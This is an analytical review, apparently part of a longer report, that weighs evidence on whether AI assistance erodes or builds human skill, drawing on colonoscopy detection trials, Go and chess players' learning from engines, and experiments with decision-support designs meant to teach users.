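A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting change in how often endoscopists detected polyps. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

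| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the software's removal differed significantly from its rate before. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. Their odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so their true rate could have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 per cent or risen to almost 31. That range overlaps the Polish one, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

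The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool have no reason to search less because of it, so the Norwegian doctors' steady results are weak evidence that doctors who rely on one would keep their skill.

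In the less experienced group, ordinary learning could hide a loss caused by the software. Their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and doctors at that stage should be improving anyway. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may fade once doctors no longer use the software. Yuichi Mori co-authored both the Polish study, which found evidence of deskilling, and the Norwegian study, which is the main evidence against it.

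Results from Japan count against that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a hospital that installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. For three years, doctors moved between rooms with and without the software, much as the Polish doctors moved between days with and without AI. The researchers compared 2,356 aided patients with 2,356 similar unaided ones, and used a running total to track whether each group of doctors was getting better or worse at detection. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the software arrived continued to improve without it, and the others showed no significant change.

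This study was not randomised either, and three years of experience could conceal a loss of skill. The patients also differed despite the matching. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), in which the researchers answer two critics, reports that doctors found invasive cancer in 31 of the unaided patients and 16 of the aided ones. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the software is unlikely to have caused the difference. The researchers attribute it to unmeasured characteristics of the patients.

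None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to get used to the software or go without it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The Polish result is still a reason to look for a loss of skill in other clinics, but the Norwegian and Japanese studies make it hard to argue that regular use generally causes such a loss.

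Doctors who learn with the software from the start could be affected differently. In a retrospective study of six endoscopists, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that those who had trained with the software later scored better on quality measures when working independently. That is the opposite of never-skilling, though six people are too few to tell whether the training or differences in talent explain the result.

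A larger study in American veterans' hospitals found that the software raised adenoma detection, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The study compared hospitals with and without the software, so it measured how well endoscopists performed with its help. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an accompanying editorial, which warns that the software could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

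### From spotting polyps to choosing among options

Detection software draws the doctor's attention to spots but does not present options, so the doctor judges each spot separately. The closest match in the earlier cases is the red cell in the pilots' airport table, which also drew attention without indicating what to do.

The Polish result would apply to people who choose among computed plans or diagnoses only if all of these assumptions hold:

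- The software caused the fall in detection, rather than the change in patients or some other event that winter.
- People who expect a list of options put less effort into thinking of their own, as doctors who expect a mark on the screen may put less effort into looking.
- The system shows its options before the person has tried to come up with any.
- Comparing options does not by itself maintain the ability to think of them.
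- People get as little feedback on their unaided work as endoscopists do.

The evidence for the first assumption is weak. The second is plausible but untested, because watching a video for small irregularities differs from devising a plan. Attention can lapse within weeks and return just as quickly, while knowledge tends to fade over months or years. Airline pilots kept their hand-eye skills longer than their ability to navigate, so a study of visual search could even underestimate the loss of planning skill.

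The third assumption holds for some designs but not others. A doctor who lists possible diagnoses before seeing the computer's list still does the search in every case, while a battle manager who starts from a ranked list of plans does not. The fourth seems likely, because pilots who drew their own routes examined them leg by leg, and most of those who received a finished route did not.

The fifth assumption is doubtful for some of the other jobs. An endoscopist who overlooks a polyp usually never finds out, so has no reason to search harder next time, whereas a grid operator whose plan fails sees the line overload. Such feedback won't necessarily prevent a decline in skill, but it makes any decline easier to notice.

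### How little the reviews have to go on

For *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) searched three databases and selected 22 papers on the subject. Six reported interviews about people's attitudes and experiences, fourteen were reviews or essays, and two were opinion pieces. None of these designs measures what doctors can do without AI.

The papers identify physical examination, diagnosis, clinical judgement and communication with patients as the skills at risk. Natali and colleagues point out that the papers disagree about cause and effect. Some treat overreliance as the cause of deskilling, while others treat it as a consequence, since a doctor who has lost a skill has little choice but to rely on the software. Both could be true, in which case a small loss of skill might lead to more reliance on the software and then to further loss.

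Later reviews have more evidence to draw on, but still not much. *Augmentation or erosion*, which covers AI and diagnosis more broadly, closely appraises nine studies, and only the Polish one tested skill without AI after a period of use. It classifies the Polish result as a signal, its term for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design that other factors could distort. Heudel, Crochet and Filori describe the empirical studies as few but consistent in showing that AI can impair doctors' performance or reduce their opportunities to maintain skills. That conclusion is too strong for unaided colonoscopy, where the Norwegian and Japanese results point the other way.

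Reviewers disagree partly because they count different things as deskilling. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) distinguishes accounts in which skills fade through disuse, accounts in which AI distorts a doctor's judgement, and those in which doctors lose their independence and merely approve the software's output. An experiment in which doctors follow wrong advice is evidence of distorted judgement, but it doesn't show what they could do alone. Disuse doesn't explain the Polish result very well, because the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without the software.

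The Association of American Medical Colleges reports that nearly 75 per cent of clinicians in an industry survey worried about deskilling, but it notes that there is still little empirical evidence that deskilling will be widespread.

### Practising with the software off

The most common proposal is to have doctors regularly work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the software turned off, and want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose similar sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence and specific teaching on serrated lesions. They add that professional societies are writing guidelines for such training based on scarce evidence.

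None of the colonoscopy studies cited here tested whether sessions without AI preserve skill. The Polish clinics came close to such a test by accident, since the software was off for 47 per cent of procedures after its introduction. If the software caused the fall in detection, frequent work without it was not enough to prevent that fall. The Japanese doctors also alternated but kept their skill, so alternation may still help under conditions that nobody has identified. Students who alternated between a slide rule and a calculator lost almost as much accuracy as those who used the calculator throughout, though they had only a few sessions.

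Switching the software off lets doctors practise, but it doesn't show them what they missed. A clinic could instead run the software with its marks hidden, then show them to the doctor after the search. The doctor would search unaided and learn of possible misses in time to look again before the patient leaves. Some of the marks would be false alarms, but the doctor could check them. This would resemble the arrangement in which physicians write their own diagnoses before they see the computer's.

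Unaided practice on real patients can also leave adenomas undetected. If the software raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, then for every 100 patients examined without it, doctors will fail to find any adenoma in about eight who have one. The number may be lower in everyday work because, as Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori note, many observational studies have found no benefit. Practising on simulated cases would avoid this problem, but it would help only if the skill carries over to real patients.

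Tracking each doctor's unaided detection rate, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend, will rarely reveal a loss in one person. By a standard calculation, a clinic would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from each doctor before and 800 after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent. The Polish study had an average of 42 per doctor before and 34 after. A hospital could learn more by having each doctor watch the same recorded colonoscopies once a year with the software off, after experts had marked every visible polyp for scoring. This would test only how well doctors recognise polyps on a screen, not how well they expose the bowel lining, but differences between patients could not explain a change in the score.

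## Go and chess players who study the moves an engine suggests

Go and chess players can check every move they made against an engine, a program that plays far better than any person, whereas an endoscopist who overlooks a polyp rarely finds out. Players study with engines between games, but tournament rules ban engines during play, so tournament moves show players' unaided skill. In professional Go, those moves improved after strong engines became available.

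Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other.

### What an engine shows and how it works

A player who has lost a game can load it into a study program and review it move by move. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) describe such a program, which shows three to five suggested moves, each with an estimated chance of winning, and the five to ten moves likely to follow. In an invented example, it might give 54 per cent to a move in the corner and 52 per cent to one on the side. The player can also try a different move and see how much it would lower the estimated chance of winning.

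The program uses colour to mark the best move, so it is closer to recommendation-centric support than to evaluative AI. But it will also evaluate any move the player thinks of, whereas GridOptions can't evaluate an operator's own plan.

A neural network and a search produce these figures. For any position, the network estimates how promising each move looks and how likely the player is to win. The search then explores possible continuations, and at each step it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

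*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q* is the average chance of winning in the continuations explored so far, and *P* is the network's first impression of the move. The search has tried this move *n* times out of *N* tries in total, and the constant *c* sets how much it favours moves it has rarely tried. With *c* = 1 and *N* = 100, the invented position might look like this:

| Move | First impression (*P*) | Chance of winning (*Q*) | Tries (*n*) | Value |
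|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.60 | 0.54 | 69 | 0.626 |
| Side | 0.25 | 0.52 | 19 | 0.645 |
| Centre | 0.15 | 0.40 | 12 | 0.515 |

The search tries the side next because it has tried that move less often than the corner. Over thousands of tries, it mostly tries the strongest moves. The engine then chooses the move it has tried most, as Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) explain in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*.

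The percentages an engine gives for its suggested moves assume strong play afterwards. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people, who would have to find a precise series of good moves to benefit. If a winning line needs five such moves and a player finds each one 80 per cent of the time, the player will complete the line only 33 per cent of the time. A simpler move with a lower score may then be the better choice.

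### Professional Go before and after open engines

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind published some of its games but never released the program. Free engines of similar design followed in 2017, beginning with an update to Leela in February and its successor, Leela Zero, in October.

Shin and colleagues scored 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and early 2020. For each move they calculated

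gap = *V*(position after the engine's move) − *V*(position after the player's move)

where *V* is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the engine's move would leave the player with 52 per cent and the player's own move leaves 49, the gap is 3 points.

The gap hardly changed in the nineteen months after AlphaGo's victory, then clearly narrowed once players had Leela Zero and the study tools built around it. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned little from seeing an engine's moves and much more from seeing its reasoning, including the alternatives and their scores. The two periods also differ in that an open engine can analyse a player's own games, while AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that arose in them.

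South Korean players doing military service provided a comparison group, because they mostly stay on base without powerful computers. Their moves did not improve. After October 2017, professionals with access to engines improved by 0.28 points per move relative to these conscripts (*p* < 0.01). Conscripts also play at most one tournament a month, which could have held them back, but Shin and colleagues found no significant effect of service on players who served before AlphaGo appeared.

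Choi and colleagues analysed the first thirty moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's update in February 2017, a professional's average move was 2.47 points worse than the engine's best. Afterwards the gap was 0.76 points smaller, or about 30 per cent. Crazy Stone, an earlier program far weaker than professionals, had no such effect.

Leela was available from February 2017, so players could use an open engine for eight months of the period that Shin and colleagues treat as "AlphaGo only". This makes their comparison between seeing moves and seeing reasons less clear. The evidence that engines helped at all is stronger. Neither study could record who used an engine, but players under 27 improved more than older players, and players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower.

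### Memorised openings or better judgement

A professional who memorises the openings an engine recommends will score better without necessarily understanding the game better. Most of the improvement did come early in the game. Shin and colleagues found improvement in the first 50 moves and no change between moves 51 and 140. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional games, reports that after 2016 players matched the engine's recommended moves much more often in the first 50 moves, but only slightly more often later.

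Positions late in a game rarely repeat, so improvement there would be better evidence of judgement. Choi and colleagues found that younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than older ones over the first 30 moves, and by 0.050 more over the first 180. If the whole difference had come from the first 30 moves, the average over 180 would be about 0.034. The higher figure suggests that younger players also improved more after the opening, by roughly 0.02 points per move, a tenth of the difference during it.

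Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, even in the opening. Players could have begun copying AlphaGo's published games in 2016, but they improved little until they could analyse positions with an engine. An opponent can also depart from a memorised sequence at any time. Choi and colleagues suggest that players had the most to learn in the opening because, with so few stones on the board, they had relied most on convention there.

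*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how entangled a position is, meaning how strongly its parts depend on one another. The score is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of those dependencies. In the simplest such matrix, two groups of stones that depend on each other with strength 0.4 score 0.4, and three groups that all depend on one another that strongly score 0.8. In games from 1980 to 2026, professionals sustained more entangled positions after strong engines appeared, close to the engines' own levels. Entangled positions are harder to play but not necessarily better, and players may reach them partly by copying engine openings.

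### New moves and less variety

Engines introduced professionals to moves that human players had traditionally neglected. DeepMind (2017) describes AlphaGo's early invasion of a corner at the point three lines from each edge. AlphaGo skipped the exchanges that traditionally follow, leaving the corner unsettled. At least one professional soon tried the idea in an official game. Such moves may have improved play by leading people to question conventions that were weaker than they had thought.

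A game is novel if it departs early from all previously recorded games, while variety depends on how much games from the same period differ. If every professional adopts the same new invasion, novelty rises for a while but variety falls. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* cites earlier research linking AI in board games to better and more novel moves, but also to fewer distinct patterns. Professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then settled.

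Many players regret the loss of variety. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train daily by copying engine moves instead of developing their own style, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the engine's choice more than 37 per cent of the time. In a survey for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 per cent of the chess experts who responded agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made playing styles more alike.

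In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) measured the variety of openings played on Lichess, a free chess website where players can have an engine analyse their finished games. They compared the 15 days before each of 42 site updates with the 15 days after. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the 24 updates that concerned the analysis feature and rose by 0.19 after the other 18. The researchers sorted the updates by whether the release notes contained the word "analysis", so the link to how players used the engine is indirect.

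People who choose from computed plans could converge in the same way if they all use one system. This would be a particular problem for battle managers, because an enemy with similar software might predict their plans.

### Chess computers as training partners

Chess computers helped players long before the machines offered several scored moves. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied about 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. During those years, Western players gained an advantage, which disappeared once Soviet players had the machines too.

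The average gain was about 11 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. This raises a player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50 to about 51.6 per cent. The estimate comes from comparing regions, so it includes many players who never used a computer and probably understates the benefit for those who did.

Early chess computers always opened the same way, so they were poor practice partners when they played white and moved first. People therefore usually took white when they trained against them, and in tournaments they improved more with white than with black. This difference makes explanations other than computer training less likely.

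The engines helped only players who were weaker than the engines, and helped most where there were few local tournaments to practise in. But people with access to them became less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Computers don't make careless mistakes from tiredness, so players who trained with them saw fewer such mistakes. A military staff that practises mainly against software could likewise become worse at exploiting the mistakes of a tired human enemy.

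### Who gains most

Weaker professional Go players gained slightly more than stronger ones. Choi and colleagues report improvements of up to 49 per cent in the lowest-ranked groups and 45 per cent among the top tenth. Riedl and Bogert found the opposite on the chess site Lichess, where each analysed game was associated with more improvement for stronger players.

A likely reason is that studying is part of a professional's job but optional for someone playing online. Riedl and Bogert followed more than 52,000 people through up to 50 games each against computer opponents. Players asked for an analysis after 21 per cent of their wins and 11 per cent of their losses, though they could learn more from their losses. Stronger players were more willing to look at their losses.

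Before Riedl and Bogert corrected for motivation, analysing losses was associated with better play later, and analysing wins with worse. After they corrected for keener players using the engine more, they found no average benefit from either. That correction is debatable because it relies partly on whether a player had ever used the analysis feature before, and keen players probably discover it sooner. Players also took only 53 days on average to complete 50 games, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of years of practice. It does show that players with free access to a superhuman engine often choose the wrong games to analyse.

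### Players who ask for the move too early

*AI-Enabled Chess Training* (Poulidis) describes an experiment with more than 200 chess club members that tested how access to answers during practice affects players. For twelve weeks, everyone played against an engine set to their own level. At critical moments, the program alerted them that an excellent move existed without revealing it, and gave feedback after they moved. Half the players, chosen at random, could also press a button to see the best move.

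INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players who could request AI help whenever they wanted performed better than the others during practice. When everyone was tested without help, however, those players had improved by 30 per cent and the others by 64 per cent. Their requests had risen from about five per game in the first week to eleven in the last. Asking for help harmed learning when positions were difficult but within the players' ability, and made little difference when they were trivial or far too hard.

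Players with the button also completed 24 per cent fewer practice games, and many said that using it made success less satisfying. If improvement were proportional to practice, playing that many fewer games would have reduced a 64 per cent gain to about 49 per cent, so it probably explains only part of the difference in improvement. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that skilled players overused the button too, and that the gap in improvement was still there weeks later. The gap was smaller among more motivated players.

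Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, a blog post about the experiment, that both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part. Those members may have been less keen to begin with, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised one. Glessmer adds that when the researchers asked players with the button how they would like to train in future, the most popular answer, chosen by 40 per cent, was to train without tips.

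The button revealed one move, so the experiment didn't test whether showing several scored options would have done less harm. But the players who improved most had to search for a move before they saw the answer, like the physicians who wrote their own list of diagnoses before consulting the AI.

### Why skill could rise here, and where work differs

Go professionals can't use the engine in a match, they get quick and exact feedback, and they earn their living by playing unaided. These conditions help them learn, and few of the people in the earlier cases have all three.

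Under the ban, a move learned from an engine is useful only if the player can find it again alone. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional broke the ban by secretly using an engine in an online match. Shin and colleagues calculate that the player's average gap over the first fifty moves was 1.02 points in that match, compared with 2.35 in the player's other games.

Some chess tournaments allow engines during play. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same people in tournaments with and without engines and found that success with an engine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to a person's original chess ability. People who always play with an engine therefore have less reason to maintain that ability. Grid operators and battle managers are in a similar position, because their tools stay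 on while they decide.

The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that switching a system off some of the time may not be enough to maintain people's skill. People may also need to review their decisions and see what they missed.

An engine evaluates a player's move within seconds, regardless of who wins the game. A player can win after a terrible move if the opponent makes a worse one, but the engine will still mark the move as terrible. By contrast, doctors may never learn what was wrong with a patient, and a commander can't fight the same battle again with the rejected plan. Grid operators can get feedback most like a Go player's, because a simulator can calculate how each rejected plan would have affected the power lines.

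Even a grid simulator's feedback is less reliable than a Go engine's. Everything that matters in Go is on the board, and the engine judges it better than any person. A system used at work may leave out something important, such as the undeclared power plant or the flights already diverting to Hanover. People who adjust their judgement to match such a system could learn to overlook the same things, as well as learning what it does well.

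Professionals also have strong financial reasons to study. Shin Jin-seo won more than $920,000 in prize money in 2020, according to Choi and colleagues, all of it for moves he chose without an engine. Employers, by contrast, usually reward good results whether or not a system helped produce them. But incentives can't replace the ban. The chess-club players could earn bonuses of up to $150, and one told the researchers that the button "won't win me games against humans later on", but on average they still pressed it more each week.

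## Support designed to build the user's skill

Go professionals learn from engines partly because they have to play without them. Few employers can ban a useful tool from the job, so some researchers have tried to design tools that build users' skill as they work. They test people without help before and after a period of use, and judge the design partly by how much people improve. They hope for *incidental learning*, which happens while people are getting something else done, as when a colleague's advice about one patient helps a doctor with the next.

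### Learning from a recommendation and from an explanation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times: in a first test, in a question with some form of support or feedback, and in a final test.

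Every participant had AI support for some facts and feedback for others. The minimal feedback said only whether their answer was right. The fuller feedback added an explanation. Learning was scored as a share of the possible improvement:

learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who goes from 50 to 60 per cent correct scores 0.2, because they have closed a fifth of the gap. Three experiments tested three kinds of AI support:

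| AI support | Participants | Learning with AI | Learning with minimal feedback | Learning with fuller feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation alone | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of support improved people's answers while they were on the screen. But only the explanation shown without the answer taught people more than minimal feedback did (*p* = 0.0007), and a repeat of that experiment with new participants gave the same result. Someone who reads that avocados are high in fat still has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion, a step they can skip if they also see the answer.

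Participants in the middle row committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and its reason, but they learned nothing measurable. This suggests that committing to an answer first isn't enough for people to learn. Participants did learn a good deal from the same kind of explanation when it came as feedback on a final answer. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study feedback more carefully than optional advice. Another difference is that participants could be sure from the feedback whether they had been right, whereas the instructions warned that the AI was sometimes wrong. The chess-club players who improved most also searched first and then got feedback from an engine they could trust.

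The experiments have clear limits. The AI never made a mistake, sessions typically took about six minutes, and no participant tried both the explanation alone and the full recommendation. Participants who scored high on *need for cognition*, psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than those who scored low (0.26).

### An agent that chooses how much help to give

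If people differ this much, no single format will suit everyone. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to pick the format separately for each question. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible.

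The agent's choice depends on the current *state*, which has five parts:

- whether the user is high or low in need for cognition
- which consideration decides the question (intensity, goal, safety or a medical condition)
- whether the AI's recommendation is right
- how well the user has done so far on that consideration
- how much the user knew at the start.

The second part has four possible values and the others have two each, which makes 64 states. In each one the agent has four possible *actions*. It can give no help, show an explanation alone, show a recommendation with an explanation, or put the recommendation behind a button. Its *reward* is

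*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

Here *p* is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly and 0 if not, and *d* is 1 if the user later answers a question about the same consideration correctly without help. The designer sets λ, between 0 and 1, to decide how much the later answer counts.

Suppose that in one state a recommendation leads to right answers 85 per cent of the time now and 55 per cent later, while an explanation alone leads to 70 per cent now and 65 per cent later. The agent should recommend when λ = 0, because only present accuracy counts, and give only the explanation when λ = 1, because only later accuracy counts. The two actions tie at λ = 0.6, where each scores 0.67.

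The researchers trained the agent on records of 142 people who had received randomly chosen kinds of help. When rewarded for accuracy, the agent mostly showed correct recommendations and withheld wrong ones. When rewarded for users' learning, it withheld help less often. It favoured explanations alone for people low in need for cognition, while those high in need for cognition seemed to learn well from full recommendations too.

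Two trials, with 316 and 964 participants, compared these policies with simpler ones. In both, the accuracy policy led to more right answers than showing a recommendation every time. In the first trial, participants high in need for cognition got 75 per cent right, compared with 71 per cent for the AI and 59 per cent for people working without it. In the second, participants low in need for cognition got 77 per cent right, compared with 73 per cent for the AI.

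This complementarity depended on information that a real system wouldn't have. The researchers intended the third part of the state to represent the AI's confidence, but in the experiments they told the agent whether each recommendation was correct. A system that knew which of its answers were wrong could correct them. A real system would have only a rough estimate of its confidence, so it would sometimes withhold good advice and show bad advice. The accuracy figures are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of how a real system would perform.

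The learning policy was less successful. In the first trial, people low in need for cognition did better on the final unaided test if they had practiced with the learning policy rather than the accuracy policy (*p* = 0.02), but no better than people who had seen a recommendation every time. In the second trial, the policies did not differ significantly in how much people learned. Buçinca and colleagues note that the second trial had only 15 practice questions, compared with 21 in the first. They also suspect that none of the four actions reliably helps people learn, in which case choosing among them can't improve learning much.

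The second trial also showed that people who learn more are not always better at resisting bad advice. Among people low in need for cognition, those who always saw only an explanation learned more than those who always saw both an explanation and a recommendation, but they were misled more often when the AI was wrong. In those cases the explanation was true but irrelevant. For example, participants might read that running would make full use of someone's fitness when that person wanted to become more flexible.

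### Explaining why one option beats another

The same Harvard group then used *contrastive explanations*, which give reasons why the recommended choice is better than a particular alternative, whereas ordinary explanations list the merits of the recommended choice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), the alternative came from a model of how people without expertise tend to answer.

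One question was about Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Users read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that the AI suggested pilates. The explanation covered only how the two differ: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. A user leaning towards resistance training would see that they had overlooked flexibility.

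The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then fourteen with one of five kinds of support, then five more alone. Each question offered seven exercises. The final scores below are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Support during practice | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen alternative | 41% |
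| Contrast with the user's own choice, shown after they had made it | 43% |
| Contrast with the choice people were likely to make | 47% |

People learned more from the contrast with a likely choice than from an ordinary explanation (*p* = 0.02). They scored eight percentage points higher on a five-question test, which is less than half a question per person. The contrast reduced accuracy during practice little or not at all. People who saw it got 56 per cent right and people who saw ordinary explanations got 58 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The evidence that a likely choice worked better than a random alternative was only suggestive (*p* = 0.09), so it isn't clear how much the model of human mistakes contributed.

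Of the designs tested here, this one is closest to an option table, because the user sees two possible answers and how they differ. People followed wrong suggestions 58 per cent of the time, about as often as with ordinary explanations. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the alternative on the screen was even worse, so the experiment can't show whether a good second option would have stopped people from following a bad first one.

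How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they had learned. An employer who wants to know whether a tool teaches its users will therefore have to test them rather than rely on a satisfaction survey.

### When worse help today gives a better total

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) mathematically models the choice between helping now and teaching for later. In its main example, a program decides which tests a doctor runs, and the doctor interprets the results. A new blood test may be more informative than a throat culture, but the doctor knows how to read the culture and misreads the blood test.

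The quantity the doctor has to predict, such as a patient's risk of infection, is

*y* = *c* + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is a test result on a standard scale and each *a* is the true weight of that test. The doctor gives test *i* the weight *h*ᵢ, which may be wrong, and has to ignore any test that the program doesn't select. If the doctor has the right value for *c* and the results are independent of one another, the average squared error is

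error = sum of *a*ᵢ² over the tests left out + sum of (*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)² over the tests used

Leaving out an important test is therefore costly, but so is using one that the doctor badly misjudges.

Suppose a doctor has two patients and the budget allows one test for each. The blood test has a true weight of 4, but the doctor gives it a weight of 1. The culture has a weight of 3, which the doctor knows. Assume that using a test once teaches the doctor its true weight.

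| Test used for both patients | Error, first patient | Error, second patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throat culture | 4² + 0² = 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Blood test | 3² + (4 − 1)² = 18 | 3² + 0² = 9 | 27 |

A program optimized for only the first patient picks the culture. It then picks the culture for every later patient, because the doctor never gets to learn the blood test. Optimizing for both patients makes the first prediction slightly worse but lowers the total. Switching tests between patients gives a total of 34 in either order, which is worse than using either test for both patients.

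The program can also give the second patient's error a weight δ, between 0 and 1. The blood test is then better if 18 + 9δ is less than 16 + 16δ, which is true when δ is above 2/7, or about 0.29. Noti and colleagues call δ the program's patience, and point out that it can also stand for the probability that there will be another decision. If a hospital's doctors are about to leave, that probability is lower, so the hospital has less reason to teach them.

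The paper proves that when the series of decisions never ends, one of the best plans is always to use a fixed set of tests from the start. The program chooses more informative tests when it gives more weight to future decisions or when the person learns faster.

The model assumes that people's errors shrink each time they use a test and eventually disappear. This can fail, as it did in the nutrition experiments, where people who saw recommendations learned no more than people who saw none. The model also leaves out forgetting. And because the program always chooses the tests, a doctor could become expert at reading results without learning to decide which tests to order, even if the program gives great weight to long-term benefits.

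### Short tips that people can ignore

In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) used reinforcement learning to find one sentence of advice for players of a computer game set in a kitchen. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who work at different speeds, and tries to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible.

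The algorithm first calculates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the best total result still possible after taking action *a* in situation *s*. It then tests each candidate tip on records of earlier players' games. Wherever a tip applies, the algorithm replaces the player's action with the recommended one and adds up the *Q* values. It chooses the tip with the highest average total.

This method favours tips about decisions that matter. If one tip would save four steps at a single point in each game, and another would correct six small mistakes that add half a step each, the algorithm picks the first. The researchers compared it with a simpler algorithm that picks the actions most common in perfect play, whether or not they make much difference.

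In the harder version, with 1,011 players, the chef left after two rounds. The algorithm's tip was "Server should cook twice", which looks like bad advice because the server is a slow cook. By the last round, 19 per cent of the players with this tip were playing perfectly, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those with no tip or with either of two other tips. One of these, that the server should cook once, came from earlier players. The other came from the simpler algorithm, and players given it did worse than those with no tip. In the easier version, with 1,317 players and a full staff, 35 per cent played perfectly with the algorithm's tip and 24 to 29 per cent without it.

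Many players ignored the tip at first, but the share who followed it more than doubled over four rounds. Players who were given the tip were also more likely to discover other parts of the best strategy, such as having the server chop once. Unlike the wildfire players, they were free to try their own plan, see it fail and then try the tip.

This is encouraging evidence of understanding, but the tip stayed on the screen in every round it was meant for, so Bastani and colleagues measured only how well people performed with the tip in view. A single rule is at least easier to remember than a table of options that changes with every decision.

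### What deliberate friction costs

*Deliberate friction* is an extra step that makes people think before they can use advice. They may have to answer first, wait a while or ask for the recommendation. Such steps tend to reduce overreliance but are unpopular, as in the experiments Miller cites. They can also take more time, according to the contrastive-explanation paper.

In the contrastive experiment, however, people who had to choose before seeing the comparison felt less competent and less free than people who saw it first, and they did not learn significantly more. They also followed wrong suggestions just as often (59 per cent of the time). Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an argument aimed at someone's own choice is especially persuasive, which could cancel the benefit of choosing first.

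People don't always dislike the extra effort. Nearly all the physicians who diagnosed cases before consulting a chatbot enjoyed using it. In the first trial of the adaptive agent, among participants low in need for cognition, those who learned more also tended to enjoy the task more. Professionals doing work they care about may welcome a demanding tool more than online participants who want to finish a paid task.

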